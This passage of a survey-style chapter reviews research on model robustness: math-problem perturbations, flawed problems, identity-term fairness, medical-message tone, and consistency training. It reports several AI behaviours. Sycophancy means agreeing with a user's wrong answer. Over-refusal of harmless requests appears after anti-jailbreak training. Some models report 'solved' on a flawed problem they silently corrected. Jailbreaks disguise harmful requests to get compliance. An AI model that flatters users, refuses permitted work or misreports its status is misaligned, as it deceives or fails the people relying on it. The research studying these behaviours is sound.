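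Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this problem and thought it minor. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution contains four equations, that difference would lower the model's accuracy by about 2 points, much less than the actual drop of 7.9 points.

A larger re-run found that the explanation depends on the model. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested 20 of the original open models and accounted for the similarity between versions of the same question. Only eight models scored significantly differently on the new versions. Those versions also had systematically larger numbers, and adjusting for their size made the difference insignificant for four of the eight models.

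Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so the model probably had trouble with the calculations. Gemma-2-9B's drop appeared only with the original prompt and had little to do with the size of the numbers. Długosz and colleagues suspect that this model had learned patterns from its training data. All 20 models are small and old by current standards.

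Requiring accuracy to stay the same when the numbers change is fair only if the new arithmetic is as easy as the old. Letting the model use a calculator would remove most of this problem, because the test would then measure whether the model chose the right operations.

### An irrelevant clause

The kiwi clause comes from GSM-NoOp, a second set by Mirzadeh's group, which adds a statement to each question that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. The drops were much larger on this set, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that they were significant for every model.

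| Model | New names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another question is about how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices are current, so the correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

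Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models with two kinds of worked examples. Eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, made little difference to several models, though some weaker ones improved a lot. This is ambiguous evidence of poor reasoning, because a reader who saw a clause in the ninth question but in none of the eight examples might well conclude that it matters. The second kind provides stronger evidence. Each of the eight examples contained an irrelevant clause and a solution that ignored it, yet Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

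### What a careful reader would do with the clause

In conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, one of which is to be relevant. A reader who applies this rule to the kiwi problem will wonder why anyone would mention five small kiwis, and may guess that Oliver threw them away. But that isn't in the problem, and small kiwis are still kiwis, so 190 remains the better answer. Schoolchildren also learn that word problems sometimes contain information they don't need.

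Some irrelevant details are easier to ignore than others. *DIMSUM* (2025) distinguishes background, which fits the story without affecting the answer, from details that don't belong in the story, such as a brother's shoe size. The shoe size makes the text awkward, but no reader would use it in the calculation. The clauses in GSM-NoOp are easier to mistake for relevant information because they concern the same objects as the question.

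*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-run, tested whether the ambiguous clauses explain the drop. Apple, where Mirzadeh's group worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 generated new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. With all the new clauses, accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. With only those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

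GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because it lost 32 points in the original study. Its much smaller loss here can't be due to progress in newer models, so it must be due to the choice of clauses.

That doesn't prove that the rejected clauses would mislead a careful person. Some did change the problem, such as one that made three of a basketball player's baskets worth two points instead of three. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about last month's sale price, which a careful reader would ignore when the question gives today's price. If a language model rejects the clauses that mislead language models, the drop will shrink even if people find those clauses harmless. A second judge, Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, and the two agreed only weakly. The drop was insignificant with either selection, so the result depends less on the choice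 of judge, but both judges were language models.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares GSM-NoOp-style clauses with control filler of the same length. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, while filler with digits lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. The GSM-NoOp-style clauses lowered it by about one and a half to two times as much as the filler with digits. Models therefore react to the presence of a number and also to what the clause says about it, not to the extra length.

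Neither Mirzadeh's group nor *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports how people answer these questions. A human baseline would be cheap to collect, since the questions need only grade-school arithmetic. If 20% of adults subtracted the small kiwis, the clause would be a poor test of reasoning, and if almost none did, the models' answers would be clear errors. The scoring could also mark correct replies wrong. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so it would reject a reply that ended "190 kiwis, including the 5 small ones".

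### Edits that defeat the old method

A model that ignored every small edit would do well on GSM-NoOp and badly on problems with a changed condition. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The original method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one. Both edits change the final answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorized one. A second annotator checked each new answer.

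| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. That alone doesn't show over-invariance, because the annotators wrote the hard edits to require deeper mathematics. A student who noticed every change would probably also score lower, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

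Huang and colleagues therefore looked at problems where a model failed the hard edit but solved an easier version. After inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from carrying over the old method or the old assumptions. For o1-mini, that is about 8% of all the hard problems. The sample is so small that the true share of o1-mini's errors could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The other errors were ordinary, such as missed cases and algebra mistakes.

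In one problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three chosen at random give presentations. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second must be neighbors, as must the second and third. The second presenter therefore has to sit between the other two. There are 10 choices for the second presenter and 2 ways to order the neighbors, which gives 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together, then solved the original problem instead and answered 1/12. It got the edited version right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

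Here the model repeated the original answer exactly, but that was rare. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the old answer. More often, a model used the old method with the new numbers and got a different wrong answer. A test for over-invariance that checks only whether the final answer stayed the same would miss most of these cases.

Showing a model the original problem and its solution helped with the simple edits. On the hard edits, some models learned mathematics they lacked from the example, but others copied a method that no longer worked. The two effects nearly canceled out, and most models gained less than 5 points. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that training on many similar problems could have the same drawback.

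These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and competition mathematics has since become much easier for AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. The scores in the table therefore don't show how often current models wrongly reuse the original problem's method.

### Problems with no correct answer

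An edit can also make a problem unanswerable. In an example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), Jonathan needs 2 more toys to have five times as many as James, who has 80, so the answer is that Jonathan has 398. The edited problem adds that he needs 10 more, which contradicts the first statement. A model that still answers 398 without comment has ignored a change that should have altered its response.

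Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested current models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems that they wrote. Each pair has a valid version and one in which a single changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible. Two independent methods of calculation had to agree on every answer. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them about flaws.

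Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. A model that rejects all 30 could still have a failure rate of up to about 10%, but the improvement over the older models is far too large to be due to chance.

Models that were better at solving problems weren't always better at rejecting flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems. The valid versions also help detect a model that rejects everything. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and each time its only stated reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

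Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem 12 times in total. In 11 of these replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported "solved". For example, one problem describes a beam whose left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but includes a gauge reading that puts the end 2.84 mm below its starting position. Fable 5.1 flagged the reading as inconsistent with the rest of the problem and did the remaining calculations without it.

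Whether this counts as over-invariance depends on who uses the reply, as it did with badly formatted answers. An engineer who reads the whole text learns about the faulty reading and may welcome the corrected solution, but a program that reads only the status would continue without detecting the fault.

Models still do badly on research mathematics, which is harder to check. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false research claims, and reported in May 2026 that models frequently claim to prove false statements. *Soohak* (2026) includes 99 problems that are invalid as written, and even strong commercial models often tried to answer them. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that models accept false theorems more often when they struggle to solve the original problem. That would explain why the same generation of models can do well on impossible beams and badly on false research claims.

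Models also have to distinguish deliberate changes from typos. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that leading models lost more than half their performance on classic elementary problems after a subtle change to the conditions. It proposes that future work aim for models that notice such changes without being too harsh on typos. A model should ignore a misspelling of "kiwis", but if someone mistypes a number, the problem may still make sense and have a different answer, and only the person who wrote it knows which number they meant.

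Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with instructions that replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked them to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

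## Swapping names, genders and other identity terms

When an edit changes "Christian" to "Muslim" or "she" to "he", whether a model should respond to the difference depends on the task, and often on the law or on people's values. People can check an edited math problem by recalculating how many kiwis Oliver picked, and an altered photograph by looking at what it shows, but neither method helps much here.

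### Giving every group the same toxicity score

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied models that score online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. A model trained in the usual way scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Words such as "gay" appear relatively often in toxic training comments, so a model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

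The perturbation set Φ(x) contains every version of a comment x in which one identity term replaces another. A model f satisfies *counterfactual token fairness* if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\leq\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x'\in\Phi(x),$$

where ε is a small tolerance. To measure how far a model is from this, Garg and colleagues average the difference in score between a comment and its altered versions, which they call the gap. As with robust error, the gap needs no labels for the altered texts, and a model that gives every comment the same score has a gap of zero.

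They tried three training methods:

- *Blindness* replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the model can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one.
- *Counterfactual augmentation* adds altered comments to the training data with the original comment's label.
- *Counterfactual logit pairing* penalizes the model for scoring the two versions differently. If J is the ordinary training loss and g(x) is the raw score before the model converts it to a probability, training minimizes J + λ|g(x) − g(x′)|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

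The models were small networks trained on Wikipedia comments. Garg and colleagues measured the gaps on short comments from another forum, using 35 identity terms from training and 12 they had held back.

| Training | Gap, non-toxic comments | Gap, toxic comments | Gap, held-back terms (non-toxic) | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
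| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All the methods were about equally good at ranking toxic comments above non-toxic ones. Blindness eliminated the gap, but it scored both harmless sentences above the 0.5 cutoff, so the model now wrongly flags both. Logit pairing classifies both correctly.

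The protection hardly extends to groups missing from the word list. "Christian" was one of the held-back terms, and the blind model scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16 but "Some people are Jewish" at 0.61. Swapping single words also produces odd sentences. For example, changing "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church" only makes sense if "church" changes too. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to several identity terms at once.

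### When the swap changes how toxic a comment is

Garg and colleagues point out that some swaps should change the score. People often use "That's so gay" as an insult online, while "That's so straight" is merely odd. Suppose the right scores are 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gives both sentences the same score must be off by at least 0.4 on one of them, so it may miss the insult or flag the harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and say the perturbation set should leave them out.

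Swaps that change whether a comment is toxic are harder to find. Garg and colleagues reasoned that swapping identity terms in a harmless comment usually produces another harmless comment, so they tried penalizing differences in the model's predictions after a swap only for non-toxic comments. They acknowledge exceptions, such as changing "black power" to "white power".

The restriction didn't work as intended. Even with a weaker penalty (λ = 1), the gap on toxic comments fell to 0.029, almost as if the penalty had covered them too. The network had learned nearly the same internal representation for every identity term and used it in all comments. So leaving invalid swaps out of the training set doesn't guarantee that the model will still respond to them.

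Of the toxic comments that mentioned a group, the model with λ = 5 missed 83 that the ordinary model caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, which leaves 56 that this problem doesn't explain. The ordinary model may have caught some of those 56 only because it treated identity terms as signs of toxicity.

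The training also halved the differences in how often the model correctly passed harmless comments about different groups, from 0.084 to 0.041. But it increased the differences in how often the model caught toxic ones, from 0.082 to 0.112. Forum operators might accept this tradeoff if they care most about letting people mention their identity, but might not if they care most about stopping abuse.

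### Questions with different answers for different groups

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research relies too heavily on uniform treatment. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. One of these, DiscrimEval, requires a model to be equally willing to approve a loan whatever the applicant's age or gender. That is sensible for loans, but DiscrimEval applies the same standard to going on a date.

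They built eight benchmarks in which some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The first four in the table are *descriptive*, meaning that the answer depends only on facts. The other four are *normative*, meaning that the answer also depends on a value judgment.

| Topic | Example | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians? | Population data |
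| Occupation | Which group was overrepresented in a given job? | US labor statistics |
| Law | May a store refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, or a hijab? | US law at the end of 2024 |
| Asylum | Which religious group could more reasonably argue for asylum? | A database of religious discrimination |
| Assumptions | Which of two guesses about strangers is more harmful? | The view that guesses matching a stereotype do more harm |
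| Remarks | Which version of an offensive remark is more harmful? | The same view |
| Affirmative action | Does a group need more representation in a job? | Labor statistics and support for affirmative action |
| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party? | The activity's meaning to a particular culture |

The benchmark on assumptions shows that the same identity term can be irrelevant to one question and relevant to another. In one story, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair. If someone asks who couldn't understand the discussion, the wheelchair is no evidence, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Wang and colleagues instead ask which guess would be the more harmful assumption, and their answer is the man in the wheelchair. A list that treats identity terms as interchangeable would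 therefore be right for the first question but wrong for the second.

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 that call for treating them alike. On the first 1,000, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the wrong group, and C "no difference". On the second 1,000, let D and E be the numbers of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two measures are

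$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}.$$

The first score is the share of real differences that the model recognizes. The second is the number of differences it recognizes divided by that number plus the number of questions in the second set where it wrongly picks a group. Suppose each set has 1,000 questions. A model that answers the whole first set correctly but also picks a group on every question in the second scores 1 and 0.5. A more cautious model that recognizes 200 differences and wrongly picks a group 10 times scores 0.2 and 0.95, and its main fault is over-invariance.

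Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B were the fairest on older tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to report differences where there were none.

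### Newer models and prompt layout

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran these benchmarks on newer models with 22 prompt layouts. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores for two of the models.

| Topic | GPT-5.5, difference awareness | GPT-5.5, contextual awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, difference awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, contextual awareness |
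|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.78–0.95 |

On assumptions, GPT-5.5 identified few of the differences in the answer key but rarely picked a group when it shouldn't have. Claude identified more of the legal differences than GPT-5.5 did but also drew more distinctions that the law doesn't support.

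Tang and colleagues conclude that layout dominates such scores. For a typical model and benchmark, it explained about 90% of the variance in difference awareness. But as with the brittleness score, this share can be high even when the scores barely vary. GPT-5.5's difference awareness varied by only 4 points on legal questions, but by 26 on assumptions, which is enough to matter.

A model with a low difference awareness score may still be able to recognize differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. The researchers first asked each model whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, then asked for its decision. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and normative benchmark.

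But the models often answered the first question poorly. Half the situations called for different treatment, but Llama-3-8B chose it at least 98.9% of the time on every benchmark. On two benchmarks, the models' final decisions were about equally good whether the researchers supplied the right or wrong answer to the first question. The higher scores may therefore come partly from the models picking a group more often, which difference awareness rewards and never penalizes.

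### Gender, tone and typing in patients' messages

Medical advice is a harder case because a patient's gender is sometimes relevant to treatment. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that they considered clinically irrelevant. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Four models, including GPT-4 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, answered each message. A smaller model then identified whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

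The models sometimes changed their advice even when given the same message twice, so the study subtracts that variation. The table shows the remaining increases, in percentage points, in how often advice about managing at home changed and how often it wrongly reduced care. Clinicians' labels, available for most cases, determined which reductions were wrong. The last column is a judgment about what a clinician should do.

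| Alteration | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced | Should a clinician ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | Often, but sex affects the risk of some illnesses |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 | Often, but sometimes the clinician should ask |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | Not if the patient now seems unsure about a symptom |
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | Mostly, though it may show distress |
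| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 | Yes, in nearly all cases |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 | Yes, unless they obscure a drug or dose |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 | Yes, unless they split a number |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| All uppercase | 5.4 | 2.9 | Yes |

The lowercase result is the clearest evidence of over-sensitivity, because removing capitals doesn't change the symptoms or the patient's history. Colorful wording, such as adding "Oh god" to a message about a rash, had the largest effect. A clinician might reasonably consider strong emotion, but it's hard to see why that emotion should justify less care.

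Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the experiment without random sampling, and the results leave some doubt about the typing findings. They assume that advice on unaltered messages would never change in this setting, and they report that the alterations changed 24% of recommendations on average. However, their table also lists 24% for the unaltered messages. If that baseline is right, changes to typing and punctuation added at most 1 percentage point, while swapping gender added 4 to 8.5.

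Removing ovarian and prostate cancer still leaves some cases where gender can matter. In one of the study's example messages, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. A common score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, adds one point for being female. European guidelines dropped that point in 2024, so whether a model should ignore the patient's sex here depends partly on which professional standard it follows.

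The swaps could also change more than the patient's gender. In one message, the software turned a boyfriend into a girlfriend and changed the gender of a nurse practitioner.

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared male and female patients. After extra spaces were added, the models made about 7% more errors for women. The men and women had different medical problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate gender as cleanly as a swap does. In a separate test with 1,333 exam-style cases, each of seven alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Swapping gender can make the original diagnosis less likely, but lowercasing the text lowered accuracy almost as much, so the medical relevance of sex can't explain the whole drop.

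In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students to judge similar messages. They conclude that the students responded less to gender and tone than the models did. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to an original message helps predict the answer to its altered version.

This measure gives higher scores to people whose answers vary more across patients. Someone who always gives the same patient the same recommendation scores 1 bit if they recommend home care for half the patients, but a model that is just as consistent scores only 0.14 bits if it recommends home care for 2% of them. The models in this study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their lower scores don't show that they changed their answers more often. The students also agreed with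 each other only modestly, so their answers are a rough standard for what a clinician should ignore.

### Who decides which differences matter

The case for uniform treatment is strong when a model screens comments or loan applications. US law generally prohibits discrimination based on characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Anyone can test for uniform treatment by swapping a word, without first deciding what each group deserves. Uniform treatment also limits the harm when a model misjudges which differences are relevant. Models often make this mistake, as the results with prompts that encouraged distinctions show.

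But treating groups the same can also be unfair or inaccurate. A store may ban headwear for all employees, but federal law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the store may have to allow a hijab while refusing a baseball cap. A model's claim that the US military draft has applied equally to men and women would be false. In medicine, Wang and colleagues cite research showing that models that ignore race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities.

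The law can therefore determine part of the perturbation set, but only for one country and period. The law can also be hard to turn into an answer key. The asylum benchmark counts a group as able to argue for asylum if a database gives it the highest rating on at least two of 36 forms of government discrimination. US asylum law also covers harm from private groups that a government can't or won't control, so the key may exclude some reasonable claims.

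The people a toxic comment targets have the best claim to say how much it hurts. Garg and colleagues note that the right difference in score depends on the cultural sensitivities of the audience, but in their study one researcher decided which pairs were asymmetric. Asking members of the targeted group would be better, although they may disagree with each other. Some may want a filter to remove a slur every time, while others have reclaimed it and want to use it among themselves. Wang and colleagues leave reclaimed slurs out of their benchmarks.

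Law and values diverge on affirmative action. The Supreme Court has struck it down in university admissions, while Wang and colleagues say that some forms remain legal in the workplace. Their benchmark expects a model to support more effort when a minority group is underrepresented in a well-paid job. Someone who opposes affirmative action could know all the employment figures and still get every such question wrong. The score therefore measures agreement with a policy, unlike the question about the draft, where a wrong answer is a factual error. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the eight benchmarks into one score.

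Another option is to leave contested pairs out of the specification, so that it requires neither the same answer nor different ones. A chatbot can then explain what the law allows and why people disagree. But a toxicity filter has to keep or remove each comment, so whoever runs the forum still has to decide whether to treat the two comments in a pair the same way.

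## Training language models to ignore a user's stated opinion

If someone asks a chatbot what 2 + 2 is and adds that a math expert usually answers 5, the correct answer is still 4. Language models often go along with such remarks. This is *sycophancy*, giving the answer the user seems to want instead of the one the model would otherwise give. The remark about the expert is a *cue*, and *consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue the same way it responds to that prompt without the cue.

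The specification is a collection of pairs, each with a clean prompt and the same prompt plus a cue that states the user's opinion. The versions of a clean prompt with cues form its perturbation set. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the requirement has to cover pairs because each answer can look reasonable by itself, and only a comparison reveals that the user's opinion changed it. The paper also recommends a second training objective alongside consistency, to prevent the model from giving the same answer to every prompt.

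### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the most widely tested method, known as BCT. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a question without a cue and record its response y, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
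3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

Step 3 minimizes −log π(y | x′), where x′ is the prompt with the cue and π(y | x′) is the probability that the model responds to x′ with y. Training doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the model's own clean response is the label.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They chose the user's suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes right, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the suggestion. If the user were always wrong, a model could instead learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

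The sycophancy rate is how often the model picked a suggested wrong answer, minus how often it picked that answer without the suggestion. On question types absent from training, this rate fell from 23% to 3%, a reduction of 86% before rounding. A control model, fine-tuned on its own answers to prompts without suggestions, reached 16%, so about a third of the improvement came from that kind of fine-tuning alone.

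The training also helped with some cues it didn't include. Across eight other biases, the average rate fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. But a misleading argument in the prompt still swayed the model 59% of the time, down from 67%, and when the model had to choose the better of two texts, the effect of their order barely changed. BCT can't target that bias directly because the texts have to appear in some order, so no clean prompt exists.

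Nor did the model become more consistent across paraphrases of a question. It had learned to ignore certain cues, not irrelevant changes in general.

Chua and colleagues think BCT is most promising for questions where people can't grade the reasoning. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3.5 argued coherently for the answer the prompt pushed it towards in 27.2% of its responses. BCT lowered this to 15.1%. The researchers couldn't tell which answers to these questions were right, so they would have struggled to correct the reasoning by hand.

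### Matching the model's internal activity

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to process the two prompts alike as well as answer them alike. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *residual stream activations*.

They first ran a test without training. They recorded the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a clean prompt, then inserted them while the model processed the version with a cue. Replacing the activations for the whole prompt at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing them at a single layer raised it to 65%.

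The 86% is probably close to the maximum. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong without any cue. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by coincidence, and a model that ignored the user completely would score 87%.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is

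$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - \text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(x)\big)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here h is the list of activations at token t and layer l, θ is the model's current parameters, and θ_init is its parameters before training. The stop-gradient sg keeps the clean activations fixed, so training can only change the activations for the prompt with the cue.

The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the example about the math expert, these are the question and its answer options, because the remark comes first. Irpan and colleagues had tried to match activations at all positions, but the model's behavior became erratic. The shared ending excludes the cue, which has no counterpart in the clean prompt, but it still captures the cue's influence, since a cue can affect only the tokens that come after it. If the cue comes last, the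 shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves ACT few activations to match.

BCT and ACT changed the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT hardly improved the score that BCT optimizes. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to two prompts while processing them more differently. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds variants that match other internal quantities, such as how much attention the model gives each token.

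### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues built their training pairs from science and reasoning questions. In each prompt with a cue, the user states a preference for a wrong answer, whereas the users in Chua's training data were sometimes right. They tested the models on MMLU questions with and without a wrong suggestion added. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier study.

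The table gives two percentages for each model: how often it avoided the user's wrong answer, then its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
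| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

BCT made every model less sycophantic and changed its accuracy by less than 2 points. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models but hardly helped Gemini.

These scores count a mistake as sycophancy even if it matches the user's opinion only by chance. Subtracting the mistakes expected without a cue, as before, suggests that BCT removed between a third and just under half of the sycophancy in each model. That is much less than the 86% in Chua's study, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

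When Gemini was trained on the older answers, its score for avoiding the user's answer fell from 86.0% to 81.4%, but it was also wrong far more often. After the same correction, the user's suggestion added about 7 points to how often Gemini picked that answer, the same as after BCT and down from 11 before training. So the older answers apparently did not make Gemini more sycophantic.

All the suggestions in this test were wrong, so a model that always rejected the user's answer would get a perfect score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later found, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, that correct suggestions lose influence too.

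### Disguised harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues applied the same idea to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. The clean prompt is the plain request, and the disguise is the cue. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, so the target was always a refusal.

BCT lowered the success rate of disguised requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. ACT lowered these rates only to 52.2% and 24.0%.

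BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% and from 98.1% to 73.1%. After ACT, it answered 81.4% and 95.2%. The sets have only 86 and 105 requests, but the drop to 73.1% is too large to be due to chance. The Gemma models' shares fell less. After BCT, Gemma 3 27B answered 93.0% of the first set, the same as before, and 89.4% of the second, down from 97.1%.

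The model is over-invariant because it gives the same refusal to a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. The training pairs didn't discourage this, since they all ended in refusals and a model could satisfy them by refusing any request with an unusual framing. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would fix the problem, but they left these out to compare the methods without that addition.

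### Training on responses written under the cue

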